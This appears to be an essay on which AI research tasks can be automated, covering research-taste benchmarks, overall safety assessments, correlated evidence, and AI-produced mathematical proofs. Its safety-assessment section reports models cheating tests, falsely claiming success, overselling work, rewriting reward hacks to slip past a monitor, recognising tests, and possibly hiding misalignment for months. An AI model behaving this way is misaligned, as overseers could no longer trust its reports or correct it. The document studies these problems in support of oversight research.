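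An agent that runs two-hour experiments without a break gets feedback 12 times a day, while one that runs three-month projects gets it four times a year, at great expense each time. Long projects are also harder to learn from, because a failure may mean that the direction was wrong or that a bug or a badly chosen dataset ruined a good idea.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* provides some indirect support for this view. It found that progress had sped up on three measures, which are concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test in which models have no external tools and which has not been a focus of recent reinforcement learning. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, so it could easily have missed a change. Companies had also explicitly targeted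 programming and mathematics, so it is hard to separate the effect of automatic checking from the effect of that effort.

Anthropic accepts that the second view could be right, and that more computing power and data may not give models the judgment that separates a great researcher from a competent one. Progress would then need a new idea, such as a different model architecture. The company thinks such a stall is unlikely because every ability it can measure has kept improving so far. That argument is weaker than it sounds, because the abilities in doubt are the ones nobody can measure well.

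People learn research judgment from very little feedback. A scientist may complete only a few dozen projects in a career, and a good doctoral student develops some taste after two or three, with a supervisor's help. Judgment can therefore be learned even when results are slow and expensive. But current models usually need far more examples than people do, so they may not be able to learn it the way a student does.

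Developers could try to supply the missing feedback by training models on experts' preferences, much as they already train chatbots on people's ratings. This would take a lot of experts' time, since TASTE needed four researchers and a round of discussion for every group of three proposals. It would also teach models to agree with experts even when the experts are wrong.

Companies could also train models on records of their own research. Anthropic's 129 moments each include a situation, a choice and what happened afterwards, which is roughly what a student learns from in a laboratory. A company whose researchers work with agents all day accumulates many such records without extra effort. But most of these records involve choices whose consequences appeared within the same session, so a model would learn more from them about debugging than about which problem deserves a year's work.

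Problems like those in TasteVal could provide more feedback, because a coding agent can try each choice and measure the result. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether judgment that a model learns from quick experiments transfers to slow or unmeasurable ones. *MIT Technology Review* treats a broader version of this as the central question about METR's results. If judgment transfers well, models that have recently improved on measurable tasks should soon improve on benchmarks such as TASTE without special training. If it transfers badly, Opus 5.5's successors may become excellent at choosing the next training experiment while still writing evaluations that METR would not use.

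The existing benchmarks are too small to settle this quickly. On TASTE's 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of roughly 10 points, so a rise from 60% to 70% could be luck. Baig and colleagues call for larger and more varied tests. It would also help to carry out some of the proposals and compare how the experts' favourites and the models' favourites turn out. Coding agents have made that much cheaper, but an agent's failed attempt would not prove that the proposal was bad. People would also still have to decide which finished projects had been worth doing.

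## Deciding whether a model is safe

Before a company releases a new model, it has to decide whether the release would be dangerous. No single test can settle this, so people have to weigh test results, observations from training and experience with earlier models, and reach one judgment. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute call this judgment an overall safety assessment. They argue that automating the research behind it could produce assessments that are convincing but badly wrong, even if the AI agents doing the work are not trying to deceive anyone.

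### What the assessment combines

An overall safety assessment can be a formal argument, a risk report, a collection of experiments or one person's opinion. Anthropic published one such assessment, the *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), for Claude Mythos Preview. The company considered separately whether the model would attempt something harmful, such as sabotaging safety research or copying itself to outside computers, and whether the attempt would succeed despite the company's monitoring and security.

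To answer the first question, Anthropic used an audit that tried to provoke bad behaviour, records of how its own staff had used the model, checks on the training process, experience with earlier models, and tests of whether the model could reason or act in secret. For the second, it used evidence about its monitoring and security systems, and the secrecy tests again. It concluded that the risk was "very low, but higher than for previous models".

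That conclusion did not come from a formula. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned model on nearly every measure, but thought it probably posed the greatest alignment risk so far, because staff gave it harder work, more access and less supervision. The company compares it to an experienced mountain guide, who may be more careful than a novice but takes clients up more dangerous routes. Someone has to decide how far the model's better behaviour makes up for the added risk from how it is used.

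Deciding whether a model is safe is a fuzzy task. It has no clear criteria for success, and Bowkis and colleagues argue that human judgment on such tasks is systematically flawed. They contrast it with recognising a bus in a photograph, which is hard to define precisely but easy for people to judge.

Experts can also disagree about much the same evidence. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. But METR, which had seen extensive non-public data, thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Asking more people doesn't necessarily help. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers Anthropic's February report, cites METR's own research on how difficult it is to get calibrated answers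 from staff surveys.

Calibration matters because Bowkis and colleagues want the assessment to be a probability that developers can rely on. If a well-calibrated assessor gives each of a hundred models a 1% chance of being dangerous, about one of them will be dangerous. Nobody can check a verbal estimate such as "very low" in this way, and a company assesses too few models to check a numerical estimate either.

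### How honest agents could mislead their developers

Bowkis and colleagues examine a plan that several researchers have proposed in different versions. In this plan, people and today's agents work together to align the next, more capable model and estimate the probability that it is not scheming, meaning that it isn't strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If the risk looks low enough, the developers deploy the model, which then helps to assess its successor. People hand over more of the research each time.

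Bowkis and colleagues focus on the risk that the plan fails but the developers believe it has succeeded. They set aside sabotage by assuming that the agents doing the research are not scheming, although the agents may still occasionally cheat on a test. They also set aside the possibility that nobody finds a way to align the next model, in which case the developers would at least know that they had failed.

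Researchers cannot safely test an advanced model by giving it a real chance to do serious harm, so they rely on indirect evidence. They test its honesty, examine its internal activity, or study weaker models that they have trained to misbehave. Suppose a model answers 99% of the questions in an honesty test truthfully. Even if that score is accurate, it takes judgment to decide whether the model would also be truthful about its own sabotage. If human graders tend to overrate this kind of evidence, AI agents trained on their grades will learn to overrate it too, and the graders are unlikely to notice the mistake when they review the agents' work.

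Routine work involves many smaller judgments of this kind. An agent that searches for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build a realistic scenario and how to interpret an ambiguous transcript. Each decision affects what the final result means, and a reviewer cannot examine all of them.

Current models make errors that make their work look better than it is. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AI systems that oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they clearly have not, mostly on larger and more difficult tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite figures from the companies that show similar behavior. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. The figures support the claim that models make more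 errors as tasks get harder. But people can still catch many of these errors fairly easily, so the figures are much weaker evidence that reviewers would miss errors in safety research.

### Why mistakes in automated research are harder to spot

Human safety research also contains undetected errors, so the argument depends on automated research being worse in this respect. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect that it will be.

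Training rewards agents for work that people approve of, so it tends to remove the mistakes that reviewers notice and leave the ones they don't. One Anthropic experiment shows how strong this kind of pressure can be. Anthropic took examples of reward hacking that its training monitor reliably caught and had Mythos Preview rewrite them to avoid detection. After one attempt, the monitor still rated every example as a severe issue. After up to 50 attempts, during which the model could read the monitor's reasoning, about 40% were no longer rated severe. Anthropic considers this test unrealistically harsh because it does not train its models against the monitor. But developers do train models on human approval, which could have a similar effect without anyone telling the model to hide anything.

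Agents also make mistakes that people would not. An agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", where the model being tested could see the name. A human researcher is unlikely to do this, so a reviewer may not think to look for it. Models can also pick up subtle clues about who wrote a text, so a model could recognize a test from details no human reviewer would check.

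Agents' results are more correlated than those of human researchers. Copies of one model share weights and training data, so if one copy misjudges an experiment, the others may well misjudge it in the same way. Human researchers have had different teachers and read different books, and they tend to make different mistakes.

Agents can produce far more results than people can read carefully, and reviewers under pressure to keep up will miss more mistakes. When an assessment relies on thousands of results, there are also many more pairs that might share a hidden assumption.

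Finally, people may be unable to follow the arguments at all, which would leave them unable to find mistakes. A method for aligning a superhuman model might depend on unfamiliar concepts, or on patterns that an agent has learned from more data than any person could study.

The last reason applies mainly to models well beyond human ability, while the other four could already matter. Bowkis and colleagues do not estimate the size of any of these effects. Automation also has some advantages for a reviewer. For example, METR could check agents' results on the NanoGPT speedrun by re-running their final programs, because the contest has a score. But a score can also introduce errors. In the weak-to-strong experiment, people designed the measure that agents optimised. If agents start to design such measures, an unnoticed flaw in one will affect every project that uses it.

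### Combining evidence that shares a weakness

An assessment can be wrong even if every result in it is sound. Suppose a developer runs three checks on a model, and each check misses a certain fault 10% of the time. If the checks fail independently, the chance that all three miss the fault is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

Now suppose the checks share a blind spot that makes all three fail together 5% of the time. Each check still misses the fault 10% of the time overall, so outside the blind spot it must miss at some lower rate q, where

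0.05 + 0.95 × q = 0.10

This gives q ≈ 0.053. The chance that all three checks miss the fault is therefore

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.0501, or about 5%

That is 50 times as high as before, although no individual check has become worse. To see how this affects an assessment, suppose that a model without the fault always passes, and that the developer initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the model has the fault.

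| Checks the model has passed | Chance that a faulty model passes | Chance that this model has the fault |
|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | 2.4% |
| Three independent checks | 0.1% | 0.025% |
| Three checks with a shared blind spot | 5% | 1.2% |

A developer who wrongly assumes the checks are independent will estimate the risk at about one in 4,000 when it is about one in 80. Adding more checks with the same blind spot would hardly help, because they cannot reduce the risk below about 1.2%.

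Each check's own record would not reveal the shared blind spot, since each check misses 10% of faults with or without it. The developer would have to plant faults and count how many get past every check. Out of 100 planted faults, about five should get past every check if the blind spot exists, and probably none if the checks are independent. Anthropic has run similar tests four times, using models it deliberately trained to be misaligned. The most recent model introduced bugs into code, but only after people had used it several times with the same memory file. Such tests can find only the blind spots that somebody has thought to test for.

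Looking at the checks only in pairs can also be misleading. Suppose each fault gets past only the first of three checks, only the second, only the third, or all three, and these four cases are equally likely. Each check then misses half of the faults, and a quarter of the faults get past any given pair, just as they would if the checks were independent. But a quarter also get past all three checks, compared with an eighth if the checks were independent.

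Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each provide evidence that the next model is not scheming. Together, the papers would give false reassurance if they all relied on the same theory of how models behave and that theory was wrong. New abilities can also suddenly give many papers the same flaw. If a model learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that had ruled this out would become unreliable.

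Anthropic describes the sources behind its assessment of Mythos Preview as "often independent", but some are clearly connected. The secrecy tests support the answers to both of its main questions. If those tests underestimate the model's ability to hide its behaviour, the audit is more likely to have missed a problem and the monitoring is more likely to miss an attack. Multiplying the small probabilities of these two failures would then understate the risk.

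Anthropic also discloses a technical error that may have affected several kinds of evidence. In about 8% of training episodes, the code that calculated the model's reward had access to its private reasoning, which might have taught the model to keep incriminating thoughts out of that reasoning. Anthropic does not know how much the error changed the model's reasoning. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic's experience with earlier models is part of its case that Mythos Preview is safe.

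A model may also recognise tests and behave better in them, which could make all tests of behaviour wrong in the same direction. Anthropic guards against this mainly by monitoring real use by its staff. It also suppressed the model's internal signals for recognising a test. The model then cooperated somewhat more with harmful instructions, while deception and power-seeking changed little. Anthropic concludes that the remaining risk is low, though it accepts that everyday use is less varied and less adversarial than its tests.

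Anthropic's later Risk Report, from August, makes explicit the shared assumption that models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a reader's guide to the report, identifies this as the central claim. Many of the other claims rest on the reasoning that if Anthropic has seen no sign of some kind of misalignment, it is probably absent. This is reasonable if the models cannot hide misalignment, but many of the claims fail together if they can.

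An outside review adds less independent evidence than it might appear to. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Reviewers who work this way can find faulty reasoning, but if the company's data are wrong, they will probably be misled too. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

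### The outcome nobody can safely observe

Scientists often make errors of judgment, and later experiments usually expose them. In the nineteenth century, most physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether. They gave up the idea after Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiments and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905.

*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (Griffin, 2026) explains why this kind of correction could fail completely for alignment. Researchers often have to choose between direct feedback and safe feedback. For example, giving a new drug to patients shows directly whether it works, but if the drug is poisonous, the patients may die. Testing it in a petri dish is safe, but the result may not carry over to people. Griffin calls tasks "unsafe to verify" when the informative test is dangerous.

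The most direct test in alignment research is to deploy the model, but if it is superintelligent and misaligned, developers cannot wait for a catastrophe and then correct it. Capabilities researchers rarely face this problem, because they can measure most improvements safely. Griffin also doubts the obvious safe substitute, training agents to produce research that looks good to human evaluators.

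Drug developers deal with this by starting with a few volunteers and low doses, and AI companies can also release a model in stages. Anthropic first deployed Mythos Preview internally, then gave access to a small number of customers. The most worrying behaviour in the early stages, such as reckless attempts to get around obstacles, appeared when staff used the model and not in the company's evaluations. Anthropic admits that it did not know how much risk the model posed when it first deployed it internally. Its judgment was therefore too optimistic, and the company corrected it through real use without a disaster. A similar misjudgment about a much more capable model could do far more harm.

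Staged release is also better at finding careless misaligned models than patient ones. Anthropic accepts that a misaligned model could in principle behave well for many months after public release to avoid being caught. It considers this very unlikely for models up to the level of Opus 4.6, because it would expect some warning from earlier, clumsier attempts.

### Splitting the judgment into checkable parts

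If developers cannot learn from a disastrous mistake, agents have to do fuzzy tasks well the first time. Developers could start by improving the human judgments they use for training, for instance by choosing better judges or organising structured discussions. Discussion raised agreement between researchers in TASTE, but people can agree and still be wrong. Bowkis and colleagues expect such measures to be insufficient.

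A more ambitious approach is to split a fuzzy task into parts that people can check. In AI debate, for example, two AI systems argue about a claim, and each tries to find the weakest step in the other's case. A human judge may then need to examine only the step they disagree on. In other methods, AI assistants help people evaluate each part. Researchers call these methods scalable oversight because they are meant to help people oversee work that is too large or difficult to judge directly.

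One objection is that some of the parts will be fuzzy too. Someone assessing whether a model is scheming might have to judge the relevance of an experiment on a different, deliberately misaligned model. Experts could disagree about that, and a wrong answer could invalidate the whole assessment. Bowkis and colleagues reply that splitting still helps if people judge each part more reliably than they would judge the whole. They consider it an open question whether this holds for alignment research.

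Putting the parts back together is also difficult. An ordinary debate is a chain of deductions, so the conclusion follows if every step is valid. In a safety assessment, each part contributes a probability, and these probabilities may depend on one another. A judge could evaluate all three checks in the earlier example correctly and still be wrong about the total risk by a factor of 50. Bowkis and colleagues say that existing methods do not handle this satisfactorily.

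Researchers have suggested developing methods that explicitly model the connections between pieces of evidence, perhaps borrowing from forecasting and from engineers' safety cases. One proposal for safety cases is to map how pieces of evidence depend on each other. This helps with known connections, such as two papers that use the same technique, but not with connections nobody has noticed.

They also suggest having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people can check properly. Developers would score the condensed version by whether a separate agent could use it to predict the conclusions of the original research. Reviewers would then have fewer connections to understand. However, if most of the original conclusions share an error, a condensed version could score well by reproducing it. Simply asking an agent to pick out the most important papers has a similar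 weakness, because people would have to trust its choice.

### Training on tasks that people can check

Developers could instead train agents on tasks with reliable answers and hope that the skill carries over to tasks without them. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent meant to design experiments that reveal whether a model is honest. People cannot reliably grade those designs, but they can train the agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests. In doing so, the agent may learn what makes models behave honestly, which would also help it design new experiments.

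It might equally have learned only how models behave in those tests. If the tests measure honesty poorly, the training has the same flaw. Developers cannot tell whether the skill has carried over, because they would have to grade the experimental designs, which they could not do in the first place.

Models already do well at fuzzy tasks such as writing. Bowkis and colleagues argue that developers can train models on writing directly because people are good at judging it. That success is weak evidence of how well models will do on tasks where human feedback is unreliable.

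They see two ways to meet the objection. Researchers could learn enough about how training generalises to predict when a skill will carry over, or they could use scalable oversight to grade a sample of the difficult work and check whether the training worked. The second option makes this remedy depend on scalable oversight, but developers would need that expensive method only for checking, not for all of the training.

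Researchers can test both remedies on problems whose answers they know but the participating people or agents don't. For example, non-experts could use an oversight method to judge work that experts can grade, or an agent could attempt a research problem that people solved after its training data ended. A method that failed such a test would probably fail on harder problems too. Passing would be less conclusive, because the method would eventually have to work where no expert knows the answer.

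### Relying on work that people can measure

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, is more optimistic. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike (2026) agrees that there has been little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, even though his team focused much of its oversight research on them in 2025. But he thinks developers may be able to automate much of alignment research without solving them. Researchers can already measure progress on several problems, including weak-to-strong training, and can write detailed scoring guides for other problems. Agents with poor taste could try many ideas, keep the interesting findings and replicate those many times.

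Replication helps against chance errors, but it does not remove a weakness that every replication shares. In the example of the three checks, running more of them would not reduce the 5% blind spot. People would also have to vary the models, methods and assumptions. While they can still follow the research, they may notice a recurring mistake and change the agents' instructions.

Leike's stronger argument is that people only need to build an AI researcher that is about as good as they are and that they trust to continue the work of aligning a superintelligence. People could understand what such a researcher did, so the concern about incomprehensible arguments would not yet apply. The pressure to please reviewers, the shared errors and the volume of results would remain problems. Developers would also need an overall safety assessment of the model before they handed the work over, though they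 could still check its research.

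## What separates the automated tasks from the rest

Programs can time a training script in minutes but can't score a judgment that a model is safe. The two jobs also differ in how long they take, how clearly their goals can be stated, and how easily several workers can share them. Comparing only these two therefore can't show which difference matters for automation, but the three kinds of work between them help narrow it down. The entries below are rough because every kind of work includes easy and hard tasks.

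| Work | Human time | Goal and test | Splitting | Planning ahead | Checking | AI performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up training code | Hours to days | Fixed in advance | Partial, since each fix changes what to fix next | Poor | Minutes; reliable if someone looks for cheating | Better than skilled people on small programs |
| Laboratory software | Minutes to months | Clear for most bugs, vaguer for large changes | Good for separate changes | Moderate | Tests take minutes but miss faults; human review is slow | Writes most of Anthropic's code; fails most complex inference tasks at OpenAI |
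| Open problem with a score | Days to weeks | Score fixed, method open | Good, since agents can test ideas in parallel | Poor | Hours; agents can game the score | Far ahead of two researchers on one problem; behind the human record on another |
| Choosing experiments, designing evaluations | Minutes to days for the choice itself | Loose | Poor | Moderate | Often months; experts disagree | Ahead of people in one test with measurable results, behind elsewhere |
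| Overall safety assessment | Weeks or more | Loose | Possible, but the parts are hard to recombine | Poor | No safe direct test | Supplies evidence; people make the judgment |

### Length, specification and splitting

Forecasters rely on a task's length more than on any other property, and within one kind of work it is a fairly good predictor of whether AI can automate the task. OpenAI found that its agents need more steering as tasks become more complex. Over six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

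Task length explains much less of the difference between kinds of work. Fable 5 was still improving its NanoGPT program after a week, but it agreed with safety researchers on only 60% of the proposal pairs in TASTE, although a person can read two proposals in an afternoon. Even among software tasks, difficulty doesn't rise steadily with length, since Fithian found that a 30-minute task is barely harder for AI than a two-minute one.

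Length does most harm when mistakes go unnoticed. Suppose a project has 20 steps and an agent gets each one right 95% of the time. If nothing catches its mistakes, the chance that the whole project is right is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

Now suppose a test after each step catches every mistake and the agent gets one more try. A step goes wrong only if both tries fail, which happens with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, so the chance for the whole project becomes

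0.9975²⁰ ≈ 0.95

Projects of the same length, given to equally skilled agents, can differ in how easily the agent notices its mistakes. When an agent optimises training code, most of its mistakes crash the program or fail a correctness check. An agent that picks an unsuitable dataset on the first day of an open-ended project gets no such warning, and everything it does afterwards is affected by the mistake.

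A clear specification is neither necessary nor sufficient for automating a task. Claude found why Anthropic's training jobs were crashing, given little more than some text and access to the cluster. Work on inference code often has a clear goal, which is to produce the same outputs faster or with less memory, but OpenAI's agents still fail 75% of the complex tasks of this kind that Udinmwen reported. A specification probably helps mainly because someone can use it to write a test.

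How easily a task can be split doesn't explain whether AI can do it, although splitting helps because ten agents can try ten ideas at once. The NanoGPT speedrun is awkward to split, since a change that helps one version of the program may do nothing for the next, yet a single Fable 5 run closed 82% of the gap to the human record. A safety assessment is easier to divide, but somebody still has to combine the parts.

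Deciding how to divide a problem can also be the difficult part. An agent told to "improve sparse attention" could split the work by variant, model size or document length. If the method fails only when a large model processes long documents, an agent that tests each factor separately will miss the failure. Adding more agents doesn't provide the research judgment needed to decide which factors to test together.

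### Unpredictable work in mathematics

This doesn't settle whether AI can only do work that people can plan in advance. Mathematics is a hard test because nobody can list the steps of a proof that doesn't exist yet. For an open problem, people may not even know whether the statement is true.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (September 2026) presents a proof that this can happen when a smooth force pushes a fluid that starts at rest.

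OpenAI gave the problem to groups of communicating agents. The official statement lists four versions to prove, A to D, two in which flows stay smooth and two in which they can break down. OpenAI assigned the opposing versions to different groups, so the people who wrote the problem had already done part of the work of dividing it. The agents also attempted the other open Millennium Prize problems and some easier questions, including one about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents solved a version of that question in about 50 hours.

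OpenAI's staff took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target. They moved agents over from other problems, showed them the Euler result, and used the company's coding agent to pass useful findings between groups. The successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once. It exchanged 2.7 million messages on the problem and reached the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started.

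Another model, GPT-6 Astra, then spent 17 hours writing the proof in Lean and verifying it. Lean is a language in which every step of a proof must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A small program called the kernel checks each step, so a plausible argument with a gap in it doesn't pass.

In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that limits how far the number of primes can differ from a standard estimate. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge directed the work, first in a simpler setting and then in one where combining two ideas seemed possible. He said Claude supplied a crucial suggestion near the end.

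The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean code. The Chinese science news report *“AI攻克黎曼猜想”获Lean数学社区认证* (科学网, 2026) describes how the developers of Lean and of Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics, confirmed the proof within a day. They established that the statement came directly from Mathlib's standard definition, which specialists had already reviewed many times. Dozens of researchers compiled the code independently and got identical proof files. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem in the code was the Riemann hypothesis and not a similar claim. Lean's own kernel and several independently written programs checked the logic.

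A version of the proof in ordinary prose ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge did not publish it. Mathematicians will need a long time to understand the ideas, but they could confirm the result in a day because checking a formal proof doesn't require understanding it.

So AI can do highly unpredictable work when checking is cheap and exact. A simple calculation shows why both matter. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 is right and a team of agents makes 5,000 attempts. The chance that at least one is right is

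1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993

If agents make about 5,000 attempts and five are correct, an exact checker will accept only those five. A checker that also passes 1% of the wrong attempts will accept about 50 more, so only about 9% of the accepted results will be right. Running more agents doesn't improve that proportion. A second, independent check with the same error rate would raise it to roughly 91% by cutting the 50 wrong results to about half of one, on average. But if the second check tends to miss the same errors as the first, all 50 could pass again.

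Most AI research resembles the case with the imperfect checker, because a training run can succeed by luck and a safety test can measure the wrong thing. Prime Intellect's requirement of eight training runs deals with luck much as the second check does, but repeating a test doesn't fix a badly chosen measure.

Even when a computer could check a result exactly, experts still had some work to do. OpenAI also produced a computer-checked proof about quantum Yang–Mills theory, part of the physics of the strong nuclear force, and five physicists and mathematicians examined it. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, report that a computer settles whether such a proof is valid, and that the hard question was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". The formal theorem that OpenAI first offered was slightly too weak to establish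 that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The five experts had to write stronger tests, which the proof passed.

Mathematicians had written the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis long before it was proved, but Douglas and colleagues had to work out part of theirs afterwards. Designing evaluations in AI research is difficult in a similar way, because a program may reliably calculate a score that doesn't measure what the researchers care about. In mathematics the experts could fix the test and rerun it on the same proof with little effort, whereas an AI researcher who finds a flaw in an evaluation may have to repeat months of training runs.

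The evidence from mathematics has limits. All of the problems on OpenAI's list had equally exact checks, but the agents did not solve all of them, so a good check doesn't make a problem easy. People also chose the problems and decided where to concentrate the agents. Mathematics differs from AI research in other ways too, so the comparison can't show how much checking matters by itself. For instance, a mathematician can test an idea by thinking, without waiting for a computing cluster.

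### How a check becomes training

Developers can use a good check during reinforcement learning to make a model better at a task. When an agent later works on the task, the same kind of check shows which attempts to keep.

In one common form of reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at a problem, and training compares each attempt's score with the group's average. If two of eight attempts pass and score 1, and the other six score 0, the average is 0.25. Training then makes the two successful attempts more likely, each with a weight of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and the six failures less likely, each with a weight of 0.25. If all eight fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. Developers therefore need a great many problems that the model solves only some of the time.

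Training can't correct a wrong score. If the grader mistakenly passes a wrong answer, training pushes the model towards it just as strongly as towards a right one. A program that runs unit tests or checks a proof can grade millions of attempts quickly and with few such errors. Experts have to grade research proposals by hand, and they often disagree. Models therefore get more training, and more accurate training, on work that a program can check.

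If this mechanism is important, progress should have sped up most in areas with automatic checks. In April 2026, Epoch AI looked for changes in the pace of progress by fitting several curves to past results and testing how well each predicted later ones. Progress had accelerated on three of its four measures: METR's time horizon, a combined index of mathematics tests, and Epoch's general capabilities index. Across the three, two straight lines fitted best, one for reasoning models and one for earlier models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

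Because these measures are concentrated in programming and mathematics, Epoch AI cautions that tasks whose results are harder to verify may not have sped up as much. This caution is not based on measurements of such tasks.

The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, complicates the explanation because a program scores it automatically, like the other three, but Epoch's limited data showed no acceleration there. Epoch suggests that developers haven't concentrated their reinforcement learning on such tasks. If that is the reason, an automatic check speeds up progress only once developers train on similar work.

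The faster trend also can't be credited to reinforcement learning alone. Over the same few months, developers began to let models use much more computing power when answering, and models began to write out long chains of reasoning. Epoch AI cannot separate the effects of these changes.

The forecast *METR Time Horizons* offers another test of the mechanism. Early in 2026, it noted that horizons were growing about tenfold a year and expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute spending and could no longer grow so quickly. In November, Kinniment and colleagues still found growth of about tenfold a year, so the slowdown had not yet appeared, though the forecast also covers 2027.

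### Missing data, missing context and expensive experiments

Research judgment is harder to check than code. Records of research decisions are also scarce, and that alone could explain why AI is weaker at judgment.

The two explanations overlap, because a checker can make up for scarce human examples. A model can generate its own solutions, test them, and train on those that pass. For example, Lean code for formal proofs is a tiny part of what people have written, but models now produce millions of lines of it. Nobody can do the same with research proposals without a way to tell good ones from bad. Scarce data is probably an obstacle in both fields, but a much more lasting one where checks are poor.

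Missing context better explains some failures in engineering. Many of OpenAI's complex inference tasks presumably have measurable results, yet agents fail at most of them. The agents may lack knowledge of unusual hardware or of decisions engineers never wrote down. The tests may also miss faults that appear only under heavy use, which would make the work harder to check than it looks. The published figures don't show which explanation matters more.

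Agents do well when the context they need is in files they can read. OpenAI's staff report that agents excel at troubleshooting the company's research infrastructure, where the logs and code are available and it is easy to see whether a repair worked. Several teams that held office hours to help researchers with failing experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one stopped holding them.

Mundane problems can also hold models back, even on a short project with a built-in score. The undated note *Revisiting bottlenecks in automated AI research* describes a researcher's attempts to get models to re-implement an old workshop paper with about 500 lines of code. The program evolves three-dimensional shapes and scores them with CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a description. Models had trouble downloading and running CLIP, pursued mistaken ideas while debugging, and could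 not judge the shapes by eye. The researcher expected all of these problems to disappear within the year, but treated the models' lack of simple, original ideas as a separate weakness. The prediction seems plausible for tools and debugging.

The cost of experiments may also separate the automated tasks from the rest. If one test costs $1 million, agents and people both get few chances to learn from their mistakes. This partly explains why advice about large training runs is hard to check. It doesn't explain the results on TASTE, where the model only had to read two documents and the human experts hadn't run the experiments either.

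The need for compute to run experiments has not yet prevented AI from contributing a great deal to AI research. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues from METR's study of Anthropic that additional research labour has already roughly doubled the pace of progress without compute becoming the bottleneck. He thinks this rules out the strongest claims about compute bottlenecks, but not the more plausible claim that compute will become limiting somewhat later.

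*Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* used transcripts from METR's benchmark to statistically test several hypotheses about why agents are much stronger on some tasks than on others. It found at most slight support for any of them. It attributes this mostly to the method and the data, but also reports increased doubt that simple, measurable properties can describe the pattern.

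That doubt is reasonable for differences among software tasks, but it has less bearing on checkability. A program can score almost every task in the data, so the data can't show whether automatic scoring makes a difference, just as a study of smokers alone couldn't show whether smoking causes disease. Seeing the difference requires comparing these tasks with work that has no reliable score.

Of the properties in the table, quick and reliable checking therefore best explains which tasks have been automated. It explains why AI succeeds at long and unpredictable work but struggles with some short judgments. Even when checking is quick and reliable, an agent may still fail because it lacks context or training on similar tasks.

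### Benchmarks favour what is easy to score

Part of the pattern may come from how people choose benchmark tasks. A benchmark needs an answer key, so they mostly choose tasks that a program can score. Those tasks are also the ones best suited to AI, so AI may seem to be automating research faster than it is.

Cost strengthens this bias. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates the price of adding 50 tasks of 32 hours each to METR's collection. Having two specialists complete every task would take 2 × 50 × 32 = 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than $1 million, not counting task design. METR would have to pay the specialists only once, since a program could then score every new model. But for a task without automatic scoring, METR would also need someone to judge each attempt by each model.

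Records of real work are less selective, but the bias doesn't disappear. When OpenAI calculated how often its agents succeeded, it left out tasks whose outcome its classifier could not determine. Suppose 60% of tasks have a clear outcome and agents succeed at 70% of those, but they succeed at only 30% of the others. The published rate would be 70%, while the true rate would be

0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54

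These numbers are invented, and agents might do just as well on the tasks that OpenAI excluded. Nobody can tell from the published rate.

The bias could distort trends as well as levels. Developers train on tasks similar to those in benchmarks, so scores may rise faster than performance on other tasks. Naam reports that from June to October 2026, OpenAI's internal time horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly than METR's extrapolated trend. His comparison depends on the same uncertain conversion as his estimate of the gap. Still, one would expect the gap to widen if training had improved benchmark performance more than performance on ordinary research.

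Selection can't explain the whole difference, because models also do worse on judgment tasks when the same organisation tests both kinds. METR's November tests, for example, covered evaluation design and philosophical arguments as well as software. But the judgment tasks also differed from the software tasks in subject and context.

In a better experiment, researchers would give agents the same weak-to-strong problem, data and computing budget, but switch off the scoring server until the agents had submitted a final method. If the agents still came close to 0.97, the score would have mattered mostly through earlier training. If they fell towards the human result of 0.23, most of their advantage would have come from checking their ideas as they worked.

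## How automated tasks change the pace of AI research

AI agents have made some research tasks dozens of times faster, but nobody has measured a comparable increase in the pace of AI progress. In November METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had before October 2025. How much a faster task speeds up research overall depends mainly on the other parts of the process, including slower human work and the computing power that experiments need.

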